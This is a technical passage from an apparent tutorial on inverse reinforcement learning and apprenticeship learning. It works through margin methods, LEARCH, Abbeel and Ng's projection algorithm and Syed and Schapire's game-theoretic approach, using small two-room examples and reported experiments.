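$$\sum_{s} \min_{a \ne a_1} \Big\{ \big(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \Big\} - \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1$$

over all rewards in the solution set with $|R(s)| \le R_{\max}$ in every state. Here $P_a(s)$ is the row of the transition matrix for state $s$, and $\lVert R \rVert_1$, the L1 size of the reward, is the sum of its absolute values. The problem is a linear programme, meaning that it comes down to maximising a weighted sum under linear inequalities, which standard software does quickly even with thousands of unknowns.

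Restricting the search to the solution set keeps the demonstrated policy optimal. Maximising the sum of gaps favours nontrivial rewards, because every gap is zero under a trivial one. Doubling a reward doubles every gap, so the bound $R_{\max}$ is needed to stop the sum from growing without limit. The penalty favours simple rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* compares it to regularisation in supervised learning, and adds that an L1 penalty tends to leave only a few states with nonzero reward.

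In the two-room world, each room has one alternative action, and the gap is $x - y$ in both. (The Q-values differ by half as much, but the formula leaves out the constant factor $\gamma$.) The objective is therefore

$$2(x - y) - \lambda(|x| + |y|).$$

Raising $x$ above zero by one unit adds 2 to the objective but incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, and so does lowering $y$ below zero by one unit. If $\lambda$ is less than 2, both moves increase the objective all the way to the bound, so the answer is $(R_{\max}, -R_{\max})$. If $\lambda$ is more than 2, both moves reduce it, so the answer is $(0, 0)$. Intermediate values are optimal only when $\lambda = 2$, where every reward within the bound with $x \ge 0 \ge y$ ties.

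Ng and Russell found the same kind of jump. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a seminar paper from Darmstadt, describes a threshold $\lambda_0$ above which the best reward is zero everywhere and below which it stays well away from zero. This happens because doubling a reward doubles both the gaps and the penalty. If no reward scores above zero, the zero reward is best. If one does, scaling it up improves the score until some state reaches the bound $R_{\max}$, so the bound sets the size of any nonzero answer.

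Ng and Russell recommend a $\lambda$ just below the threshold, to get the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere. In the two-room world this advice has no effect, because every $\lambda$ below 2 gives the same answer. It starts to matter with a third room, C, worth $z$ per step and open from both of the others. If the demonstrator still always goes to A, the objective becomes

$$3\big(x - \max(y, z)\big) - \lambda(|x| + |y| + |z|).$$

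Widening the gap from below now means lowering the rewards of both B and C, which adds twice the penalty of raising A's. When $\lambda$ is below 1.5, the chosen reward is $R_{\max}$ for A and $-R_{\max}$ for each of the others. Between 1.5 and 3 it is $R_{\max}$ for A and zero for the others, and above 3 it is zero everywhere. After watching the same demonstrator, an observer who follows the advice concludes that A is good and the other rooms are neutral, while one who sets $\lambda = 1$ concludes that B and C are as bad as A is good.

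Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, teaches a version that sums the gaps to all the other actions instead of using only the gap to the next best. In the three-room world, this version gives the same sequence of answers, with both thresholds doubled. Ramachandran and Amir later interpreted Ng and Russell's programme as a search for the most probable reward under particular prior beliefs, which gives these choices a meaning that Ng and Russell did not claim for them.

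### Large worlds and recorded behaviour

Ng and Russell's second algorithm is for worlds with infinitely many states. It assumes that the reward is linear in known features, so only the feature weights are unknown. Because checking infinitely many inequalities is impossible, the algorithm checks them at a finite sample of states.

The demonstrated policy may not be optimal under any combination of the chosen features except zero. Ng and Russell therefore allow the inequalities to be violated, but penalise violations. A gap of size $g$ in the demonstrator's favour adds $g$ to the score, and a gap of the same size against the demonstrator subtracts $2g$. They chose the factor 2 by trial and kept each weight between −1 and 1. This makes the problem solvable, but the demonstrated policy need no longer be optimal under the chosen reward. For example, a reward with gaps of 3 in one state and −1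 in another scores 1, so it is chosen over a reward with gaps of 0.4 in both, which scores 0.8 and violates no inequalities.

Their third algorithm needs only recordings. It estimates the demonstrator's discounted total of each feature from the recorded runs, as described earlier, and compares it with the totals of a growing list of other policies:

1. Start the list with a random policy.
2. Choose the weights that maximise the summed gap in value between the demonstrator and the policies on the list, again counting negative gaps double.
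3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the reward looks satisfactory or the time runs out.

In the two-room world, suppose the first random policy is to stay in B. Starting from B, the demonstrator's advantage over this policy is $x - y$, so step 2 gives (1, −1). The best policy for that reward is to go to A and stay. This is the demonstrator's own policy, so further iterations add nothing. Parr calls this algorithm an important first step, though neither very practical nor efficient. Abbeel and Ng soon replaced the summed gap with a margin over the closest policy on the list.

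### Three small experiments

Ng and Russell tested each algorithm on a toy problem whose true reward they knew. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, by Shaz-5, describes the designs and reports a programmer's runs of all three.

The linear programme used a 5-by-5 grid in which an agent travels from the lower-left square to the upper-right one, where the episode ends. The agent moves in the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it goes in a random direction instead. Given a trained agent's policy, Shaz-5's programme recovered a reward close to the true one. The Gradient reproduces one of Ng and Russell's grid rewards, in which only one square has a nonzero reward, and their plots showing that the estimate becomes simpler as $\lambda$ rises.

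The feature-based algorithm was tested on the mountain-car problem, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The true reward is −1 per step until the car arrives. The state is the car's position and velocity, but the learned reward could depend only on position, through 26 bell-shaped features spread along the track. Shaz-5 reports that the learned reward captured the structure of the true reward, and the Darmstadt paper describes the two as very close.

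For the algorithm that learns from recordings, the grid became a continuous square with sides of length 1. Each action moves the agent 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus noise, and the agent receives a reward of 1 per step only in a 0.2 by 0.2 corner region. With two-dimensional bell-shaped features, Shaz-5 obtained what the write-up calls reasonable solutions.

These are easy cases for the heuristics. In both navigation tasks the true reward is concentrated in one place, as an L1 penalty favours, and on the hill the experimenters had already ruled out rewards for speed. The results show that the algorithms work when the true reward is of the kind the modeller prefers. A demonstrator with many small rewards and penalties would have been a harder test.

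### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted to steer robots across rough ground. The robot's perception system describes each patch of terrain by features, such as slope and vegetation, and its planner finds the route with the lowest total cost across those patches. Engineers have to turn the features into costs, usually by hand. Drawing a good route on a map is much easier, so Ratliff and colleagues learn the costs from drawn routes.

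Their margin applies to whole policies, and it is wider for worse policies. The modeller first chooses a loss $L(\pi)$, a number of at least zero for how badly policy $\pi$ departs from the demonstration. For a single demonstration with feature expectations $\mu_E$, the problem is

$$\min_{w,\,\zeta}\; \tfrac12 \lVert w \rVert^2 + C\zeta \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu_E + \zeta \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\,\big[\, w\cdot\mu(\pi) + L(\pi) \,\big].$$

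The optimization finds the smallest weights under which the demonstration outscores every alternative by at least that alternative's loss. The slack $\zeta$ is the amount by which the demonstration falls short of this margin, and $C$ is the penalty per unit of slack. With several demonstrations, each has its own slack.

Zero weights fail this test because they give every policy the same value, so the demonstration has no lead over any other policy and slack has to cover the whole loss. But the margin alone would not narrow the choice much. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell point out in *Learning to Search* that any weights that put the demonstration slightly ahead can put it ahead by any amount if they are multiplied by a large enough number. The margin becomes meaningful when the weights must also be as small as possible.

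An agent that starts in room B and follows a fixed rule in each room has only the three behaviours listed earlier. Suppose the modeller assigns a loss of 1 to both alternatives. The demonstrator's value is $x + y$. Beating "stay in B", whose value is $2y$, by 1 requires $x - y \ge 1$. Beating "alternate", whose value is $\tfrac23x + \tfrac43y$, by 1 requires $x - y \ge 3$, because alternating is closer to what the demonstrator does and so loses less value. The smallest weights with a difference of 3 are (1.5, −1.5). The method chooses these weights only if the penalty per unit of slack is at least 4.5. With a penalty of 0.9 it chooses (0.3, −0.3), and with no penalty it chooses zero for both weights.

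A flat loss like this stops working once random policies count as alternatives. An agent that chose B once in a thousand steps would do almost as well as the demonstrator, and the rewards of the two rooms would have to differ by 1,000 to make its total 1 lower. Ratliff and colleagues avoid this by requiring a loss that adds up over states and actions, so that small departures have small losses. If each choice of B carries a loss of 1, discounted like a reward, then staying in B has a loss of 2, alternating has a loss of 2/3, and choosing B once in a thousand steps has a loss of 0.002. Each of these policies then requires $x - y \ge 2$, and the answer is (1, −1). For routes, the natural loss is the number of places the planner visits that the teacher did not. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results after smoothing this loss, so that a route one cell away from the teacher's counted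 as nearly right.

The number of policies grows exponentially with the size of the map, but the demonstration only has to be compared with the policy that has the highest total of reward and loss. If it beats that policy, it beats them all, and finding that policy is an ordinary planning problem with the loss added to the reward. Ratliff and colleagues use this to write the whole problem as a compact quadratic programme, which is still too slow for large maps. Their practical alternative, the subgradient method, starts with all weights at zero and runs a fast route planner on the map with the loss added. It then moves the weights towards the features on the teacher's route and away from those on the planner's route, shrinks all the weights slightly, and plans again. The added loss makes wrong turnings look better than they are during training, so weights that still give the right route should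 do so comfortably once the loss is removed. With a small fixed step, the method quickly gets near the best weights. With steps that shrink over time it reaches them, but more slowly.

In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues trained the method on a single route drawn on a satellite image. A route that followed the road produced a planner that kept to roads in a different region, and a route through the trees produced one that stayed under cover. In another experiment, they used laser data from a helicopter to compare the method with two alternatives. A classifier that predicted the teacher's next move was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its routes matched the teacher's poorly because a route needs many right moves in a row. Costs learned from regions that a trainer had labelled as low, medium or high cost looked plausible on the map but also gave clearly worse routes than the method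 did.

### What the modeller adds

In the two-room world, the demonstration shows only that $x \ge y$. The margin methods return exact values for $x$ and $y$, so the additional information must come from the modeller. That information affects what the agent should do when we add the exit introduced earlier, which leads to a permanent state worth zero. An agent in A should stay if $x$ is positive and leave if it is negative.

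| Modeller's choices | Inferred rewards (A, B) | In A, with an exit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programme, $\lambda = 1$, $R_{\max} = 1$ | (1, −1) | Stay |
| Linear programme, $\lambda = 1$, $R_{\max} = 10$ | (10, −10) | Stay |
| Maximum margin planning, loss of 1 per alternative | (1.5, −1.5) | Stay |
| The same, with B's feature recorded as 10 instead of 1 | (0.03, −2.97) | Stay, just |
| The same, with weights close to (−2, −2) preferred to small ones | (−0.5, −3.5) | Leave |

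The fourth row shows a flaw in the original method that Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge, crediting Neu and Szepesvári with discussing it. A feature with ten times the range needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so a rule that favours small weights attributes the behaviour mainly to that feature. In this row, a change of units makes a demonstrator that seemed to like A and dislike B equally seem only to avoid B.

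The last row uses an option that Ratliff and colleagues offer for building in prior knowledge, which is to keep the weights close to an initial guess instead of close to zero. The option is sensible, but it shows that the usual version also assumes a value for $x + y$, namely zero. The agent is always in one room or the other, so the feature expectations of any two policies from B differ by a multiple of (1, −1), and comparing the policies gives no information about $x + y$. The sum therefore keeps the value the modeller chose, and that value determines whether the apprentice uses the exit.

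Demonstrations in several environments can replace some of these assumptions with evidence, and maximum margin planning accepts routes from many maps with different starts and goals. But Ratliff and colleagues were looking for costs that lead a planner to imitate the demonstrator, rather than trying to recover the demonstrator's true reward. They describe IRL as ill-posed, citing the zero reward, and say their method does not assume that a true reward exists. For imitation, (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, −3.5) are equally good, as long as no exit opens.

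### LEARCH: nonlinear costs

The 2006 method needed good features from the start, because it could only add them up. *Learning to Search* presents in full the method's successor, LEARCH (short for "learning to search"), which lets the cost be a more complicated function of the features. In each round, the planner finds a route on the map with the loss included, as before. The algorithm then labels the feature values along the planner's route +1, to raise the cost there, and those along the teacher's route −1, to lower it. Any standard regression method, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, can fit a function to these labels. LEARCH adds a small multiple of that function to the logarithm of the cost and repeats the process.

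Working with the logarithm keeps every cost positive, which planners such as A\* require, and so rules out the trivial all-zero cost. It also allows costs to range from tiny to huge. The log-cost starts at zero, so every step initially costs 1, and a planner that has to reach a goal takes the shortest route. The new method also drops the explicit penalty on large weights. Ratliff and colleagues argue that stopping after a limited number of rounds has a similar effect. The choice among rewards that fit therefore now depends on the regression method, the step size and when training stops. A version with linear regression rescales its updates to remove the problem with units of measurement.

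In a test with features taken only from a grey-scale satellite image, the original linear method learned nearly uniform costs, so its planner just minimised distance. The logarithmic version imitated the teacher well after six rounds. Ratliff and colleagues then used LEARCH to prepare maps for Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road robot. On a site of about 60 square kilometres, they compared planned routes with routes a colleague had drawn. The average loss was 0.675 for routes from a hand-tuned map and 0.551 for routes from the learned map.

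They also ran the robot on the same courses with both kinds of map and scored each run by the risk the robot's own sensors measured.

| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First course, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 |
| First course, hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 |
| Second course, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 |
| Second course, hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 |

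Crusher drove slightly farther with the learned maps, but faster and over safer ground. The comparison covered only two courses, though the robot went on to drive more than 600 kilometres with learned maps in official trials. The results support LEARCH as a way to produce useful costs, but provide little evidence about whether the teacher had those costs in mind.

### When no reward gives a margin

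Ziebart and colleagues argued in 2008 that maximum margin planning has serious drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They thought this happened quite often, because people act imperfectly or the model leaves out something people respond to.

The method uses slack to guarantee that the problem always has a solution, but that solution can be the trivial reward that the margin was supposed to exclude. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-room world chooses B one time in ten, which gives it feature expectations of (0.9, 1.1) from B. With a loss of 1 for every other policy, the demonstrator's policy should beat both "go to A and stay" and "stay in B" by a margin of 1. If $x$ is greater than $y$, always going to A is better than what the demonstrator does, and increasing the preference for A widens the shortfall. If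 $y$ is greater than $x$, staying in B is better. The slack is therefore smallest when the rooms have equal rewards, and the smallest such weights are (0, 0), so the method returns the trivial reward however heavily slack is penalised.

A better loss can prevent this. If each choice of B carries a loss of 1, always going to A has no loss, and the demonstrator no longer has to beat it by any margin. If slack is penalized heavily enough, the answer is again (1, −1), with a slack of 0.2 for the slips. But this works only because the modeller has marked visits to B as mistakes. The usual loss, computed from the demonstrator's own path, would count the demonstrator's mistaken visits as correct.

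By 2009 Ratliff and colleagues had found the same problem in the field, where people's routes were often a few per cent longer than necessary. If someone draws a wide detour around an obstacle on uniform grass, no cost for grass can make the detour cheapest. Each round of training then lowers the cost of grass, because the teacher crossed more of it than the planner did, and this spoils what the algorithm has learned from other routes. Ratliff and colleagues therefore rescaled the two routes' visit counts to the same size before comparing them, so that the update is zero on uniform ground. They also stopped requiring the drawn route itself to be the cheapest, and required only that the cheapest route within a narrow corridor around it cost less than all the others. Both changes improved results on routes kept back for testing, provided the corridor was not too wide. The corridor makes the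 problem non-convex, so the algorithm can settle on a poor answer, although they found the answers satisfactory with more than a few examples.

These repairs help with detours and shaky drawing, where the teacher's route is close to a sensible one. They do not model how often people make mistakes or which mistakes they make. Ziebart and colleagues tested the original linear method on 7,403 held-out trips from the Pittsburgh taxi data. Its predicted routes shared 75.3 per cent of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, compared with 72.4 per cent for always predicting the fastest route and 78.8 per cent for the researchers' own probabilistic method.

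## Matching performance without finding the reward

Margin rules have to choose one reward, and if the demonstrator makes mistakes, there may be no good one to choose. Abbeel and Ng aim only for an apprentice that does about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, and they show that it can do this without knowing that reward. The 2026 textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still teaches their method as the way to deal with reward ambiguity.

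### Close feature expectations mean close value

The argument uses the linear reward introduced earlier, under which a policy with feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ is worth $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $w^*$ are the true weights. It adds two limits: every feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. If $\mu_E$ stands for the demonstrator's feature expectations, the difference in value between apprentice and demonstrator is

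$$|w^*\cdot\mu(\pi) - w^*\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \lVert w^*\rVert_2\,\lVert \mu(\pi)-\mu_E\rVert_2 \;\le\; \lVert \mu(\pi)-\mu_E\rVert_2.$$

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 also have a Euclidean norm of at most 1. If the apprentice's feature expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, its value is therefore also within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's. This bound holds whichever weights are the true ones. The zero reward isn't a problem, because the apprentice matches the demonstrator's value under that reward too.

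Suppose an apprentice in the two-room world starts in B and heads for the wrong room one time in ten. Its feature expectations are (0.9, 1.1), against the demonstrator's (1, 1). The distance between these points is about 0.141, which bounds its loss under any admissible reward. The largest possible loss is actually 0.1, for example when A is worth 1 and B nothing. The worst reward puts all its weight on the feature with the largest gap, so the loss can't exceed that gap. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) derives this tighter bound in general.

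The demonstrator need not be optimal, because the learner's performance is compared with what the demonstrator actually achieves. The true reward also need not be an exact weighted sum of the features. If the best weighted sum is slightly off in each state, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error.

### Two algorithms

The remaining task is to find a policy whose feature expectations match the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method adapts Ng and Russell's loop for recorded behaviour, which builds up a list of policies to compare with the demonstrator. Each round now finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats the best policy on the list by the widest margin $t$, rather than adding up the demonstrator's gaps over all the policies. The loop now ends once $t \le \varepsilon$.

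When the loop stops, no admissible weights put the demonstrator more than $\varepsilon$ ahead of every policy on the list. At least one of these policies is therefore good enough under the true reward, but which one depends on that reward, which is still unknown. Abbeel and Ng suggest either having the designer inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one, or having the program mix them, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations as close as possible to the demonstrator's. In a mixture, the agent draws one policy at random before the first step and follows it for the whole run. With $k$ features, the mixture never needs more than $k+1$ policies.

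The demonstrator that slips one time in ten has feature expectations of (0.9, 1.1) from B. If the list begins with "stay in B", the first weights are about (0.71, −0.71), and the best policy for them is to go to A and stay. The demonstrator's feature expectations lie between those of the two policies now on the list, so no weights can score it above both. The widest margin is therefore zero, and the loop stops. The matching lottery is to go to A with a 90 per cent chance and stay in B with a 10 per cent chance. The last weights favour neither room, as in maximum margin planning, but here the apprentice doesn't use them.

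The algorithm may not need to infer a preference at all. If the demonstrator never slips and the random first policy happens to be "go to A and stay", the margin is immediately zero. The apprentice then matches the demonstrator perfectly without learning anything about what the demonstrator wants. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

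Finding the widest margin requires a quadratic programme, which the projection method replaces with simple arithmetic. The method keeps one point, the feature expectations of the mixture so far, and uses the arrow from that point to the demonstrator's as the weights. It then finds the best policy for those weights and moves the point along the line towards that policy's feature expectations, stopping where the line passes closest to the demonstrator's point. In the example above, the point starts at (0, 2), the arrow is (0.9, −0.9), and the point reaches the demonstrator's after moving nine tenths of the way to (1, 1).

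Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognised this as an instance of an optimisation method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. It minimises a smooth function over a convex region by solving a series of easier linear problems. Here the region is the set of feature expectations that mixtures of policies can produce, and its corners come from deterministic policies. A world with 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion such policies, but the algorithm doesn't have to list them, because an ordinary planner can find the corner that solves each linear problem.

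### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Each round of the projection method must make progress. The demonstrator's feature expectations are attainable, so the best policy for the current weights lies at least as far along the arrow as the demonstrator does, and the line to it passes closer to the demonstrator than the current point. Abbeel and Ng show that, as long as the distance is above $\varepsilon$, each round multiplies it by at most

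$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{k + (1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}}.$$

The distance is at most $\sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$ to begin with. Both versions of the algorithm therefore finish within a number of rounds of the order of

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}.$$

Zahavy and colleagues used the link to Frank and Wolfe to drop the logarithm. They also added "away steps", which take probability from policies that entered the mixture early but did not help. With these steps, the number of rounds grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, although the speed also depends on the shape of the region, which nobody knows in advance. In their tests on a 5-by-5 grid and a driving simulator, the method converged clearly faster with away steps.

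The observer also has to estimate $\mu_E$ from recordings. Abbeel and Ng prove that, for a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trajectories. This number can be enormous. With 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100. To be 95 per cent sure of losing no more than 5, the formula requires about 400,000 trajectories. That many are sufficient, but they need not be necessary, and Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe such bounds as generally loose. One reason is that they protect against every admissible reward, including rewards that the demonstrations make very unlikely. By concentrating on the likely ones, Brown and Niekum obtain useful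 bounds from several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations.

### A large grid and five driving styles

In Abbeel and Ng's experiments, a few trajectories were enough to come close to the demonstrator's performance. They used a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 square regions, with one feature for each. A move failed 30 per cent of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. Roughly one region in ten carried a positive reward.

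Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with simpler forms of imitation. One program copied the demonstrator's action wherever it had seen one and acted at random elsewhere, and it needed far more trajectories than their algorithm. Two others learned a single rule for each region and never reached the demonstrator's performance, because one rule per region cannot express a good route. The algorithm needed still fewer trajectories when they specified which regions carried rewards. The test favoured the algorithm because the true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features it was given.

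The driving experiment had no true reward at all. The simulated car travels at 25 metres per second on a three-lane highway, faster than all the other traffic, and can change lanes or leave the road on either side. Fifteen features record its lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers drove in each of five styles for two minutes. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers then chose a policy by inspection. These are some of the weights behind the chosen policies:

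| Style demonstrated | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, then prefer lanes further right | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | −0.106 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 |
| Right lane nasty: return to the road to hit cars | 0.108 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 |
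| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.009 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

Abbeel and Ng report that the program reproduced every style, as far as they could judge by watching. They say that the weights generally make intuitive sense, though they note that their theory guarantees nothing about them. The collision weights have the expected signs, while the lane weights are a less reliable description of the driver. The nice driver was meant to prefer the middle lane to the left one, but the two weights are almost identical. The nasty driver's instructions mentioned no lane, yet the weights favour the right one. The policy learned from that driver also spent about 58 per cent of its time in the right lane, compared with 47 per cent for the demonstrator.

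### A game against the worst reward

Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the 2004 guarantee is two-sided. It keeps the apprentice's performance close to the demonstrator's, so an apprentice that learns from a poor demonstrator will do almost as badly.

To do better, the apprentice needs some other information about the reward. Syed and Schapire assume that the designer knows the sign of each feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. After reversing the bad ones, all the weights are at least zero, and they can be scaled to add up to 1. The apprentice then looks for the policy, or mixture of policies $\psi$, that solves

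$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\,\big[\,w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E\,\big].$$

This is a two-player zero-sum game. An adversary chooses the weights that make the apprentice do worst relative to the demonstrator, and the apprentice chooses the behaviour that does best against that adversary. The value of the game, $v^*$, is the largest lead over the demonstrator that the apprentice can guarantee whatever the true weights are.

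The lead is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the adversary chooses first. The apprentice then knows the reward, and the best policy for that reward is at least as good as the demonstrator's.

The value of the game can also be positive. Suppose the designer of the two-room world knows that A is good and B is bad, but not by how much. The features become +1 in room A and −1 in room B, and the demonstrator that slips one time in ten scores (0.9, −1.1) on them. "Go to A and stay" scores (1, −1), which is 0.1 better on both counts, so it leads by 0.1 under every admissible reward. A designer who doesn't know a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, any departure from the demonstrator's feature expectations does worse under some reward. The value of the game then falls to zero, and the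 apprentice goes back to imitating.

Syed and Schapire solve the game with multiplicative weights. All features start with equal weight. In each round, the program finds the best policy for the current weights and compares its feature expectations with the demonstrator's. It then shrinks the weights of the features on which the apprentice does well, so that the next round concentrates on those where the apprentice lags. The final apprentice picks one of the rounds' policies at random, each with equal probability.

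With $k$ features, Syed and Schapire's method takes on the order of $\ln k$ rounds, whereas the projection method's bound grows as $k \ln k$. For 64 features, these are about 4 and 266, each multiplied by the same factor of $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2$, so only the dependence on the number of features improves. Zahavy and colleagues note that methods of this kind cannot avoid the factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$, whereas away steps can. Syed and Schapire's theorem also requires fewer demonstrations, by roughly a factor of $k$, but they credit this to a better analysis that they believe also applies to the projection method. With $n$ demonstrations, the guaranteed error still shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a rate of $1/n$ for a version with a softmax-like apprentice, but they measure the mismatch between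 distributions of trajectories, not the gap in value.

The game still makes sense without a demonstrator. If $\mu_E$ is zero, the apprentice maximises its value under the worst admissible reward. In the two-room world with known signs, that means going to A and staying there, which is what a perfect demonstrator would have taught it.

Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with features for speed, which counts as good, and for collisions and driving on the grass, which count as bad.

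| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road incidents per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator, indifferent to collisions | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method, same demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game method, same demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator, slow and aiming for cars and grass | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method, same demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
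| Game method, same demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The game method improved on both demonstrators. But after watching the bad one, it got the same figures as it did with no demonstrator, so the good driving came from the assumed signs and not from the demonstration. This counts as an improvement only if the signs are right. The bad demonstrator was trying to hit cars. If its reward favored collisions, the apprentice did worse than the demonstrator by that reward, which the signs had ruled out from the start. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm doesn't assume the signs, and it gave collisions a weight of +0.234 after watching its nasty driver.

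### One policy in place of a lottery

Both algorithms return a random mixture of policies, which is awkward to describe and can behave oddly. For example, an apprentice that drives well on nine days and steers toward the grass on the tenth may still match the expert on average. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows how to replace any such mixture with a single stationary policy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state.

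They work with $x_{sa}$, the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. These numbers must balance. The visits to a state have to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

$$\sum_a x_{sa} = \alpha_s + \gamma \sum_{s',a} x_{s'a}\,T(s',a,s), \qquad x_{sa}\ge 0,$$

where $\alpha_s$ is the probability of starting in $s$. Any set of numbers that balances belongs to exactly one stationary policy as far as the visited states are concerned: in state $s$, take action $a$ with probability $x_{sa}/\sum_{b} x_{sb}$. An average of balanced sets is itself balanced, so every lottery has a stationary policy with the same visits, and therefore the same value.

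The whole game can be written as one linear programme using the same numbers. It maximises a lead $B$, subject to the balance equations and to the apprentice beating the demonstrator by at least $B$ on every feature. Solving this programme is much faster than playing the game round by round. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 features, Syed and colleagues needed 11 seconds to reach 95 per cent of the demonstrator's value, while three versions of the multiplicative-weights algorithm took between 1,128 and 2,321 seconds.

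The linear programme runs faster, but its apprentice does less well when the demonstrator is far from optimal. One of Syed and colleagues' test drivers went at top speed and ignored cars and grass. Averaged over 10,000 random sets of reward weights, this driver scored 8.25, the linear programme's apprentice 8.84 and the multiplicative-weights apprentice 9.83. No apprentice can beat this driver on speed, so the best guaranteed lead is zero. Every policy that is as fast and no worse on the other features achieves that lead, and nothing in the linear programme favours the better ones. The same weakness appeared with two other one-sided demonstrators. Multiplicative weights did better each time even though its guarantee is identical, and Syed and colleagues suggest that the guarantee may understate what the algorithm achieves.

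### Different behaviour with the same feature expectations

Even when one stationary policy matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, other policies may match them too. This is called policy ambiguity. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-room world starts in B and has feature expectations of (0.5, 1.5). An even lottery between "go to A and stay", at (1, 1), and "stay in B", at (0, 2), gives these values. So does a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of "alternate", at (2/3, 4/3), and a 25 per cent chance of "stay in B".

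Converting the lotteries into stationary policies does not remove it. The even lottery becomes a policy that leaves B one time in three and never leaves A. The other lottery becomes a policy that leaves B two times in three and always leaves A at the next step.

| Behaviour from B | Feature expectations, $\gamma = 1/2$ | Feature expectations, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Even lottery: "go to A and stay" or "stay in B" | (0.5, 1.5) | (4.5, 5.5) |
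| 75/25 lottery: "alternate" or "stay in B" | (0.5, 1.5) | (3.55, 6.45) |
| Leave B one time in three, never leave A | (0.5, 1.5) | (7.5, 2.5) |
| Leave B two times in three, always leave A | (0.5, 1.5) | (3.75, 6.25) |

With a discount factor of 1/2, all four policies are worth $0.5x + 1.5y$, whatever the rewards of the rooms. An apprentice interested only in that value can use any of them, but the choice matters to someone who wants to predict the demonstrator, because the policies in the last two rows do opposite things after the first visit to A. The choice also matters if the reward depends on something the features omit, such as the effort of changing rooms. The match depends on the discount factor, and at 0.9 the four policies spend very different amounts of time in A.

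Abbeel and Ng's method has no criterion for choosing among these policies, and the one it returns depends on the first policy in the list. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues as a way to settle this choice, since it selects one distribution among all those that match.

### The units of the features

In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2007), Neu and Szepesvári raise a different objection, that the guarantee of near-equal performance is only as good as the designer's scaling of the features.

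Their example has two features, each with a true weight of $\sqrt2/2$, or about 0.71. The demonstrator's feature expectations are 0 on the first and some positive amount $\mu_2$ on the second. The apprentice matches the second exactly and falls short by $\varepsilon$ on the first. (The paper prints 0 for the apprentice's second entry, but its algebra needs the two entries to be equal.) Now suppose the features that really matter to the demonstrator are the designer's features multiplied by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The apprentice's value as a fraction of the demonstrator's is then

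$$1 - \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_2}.$$

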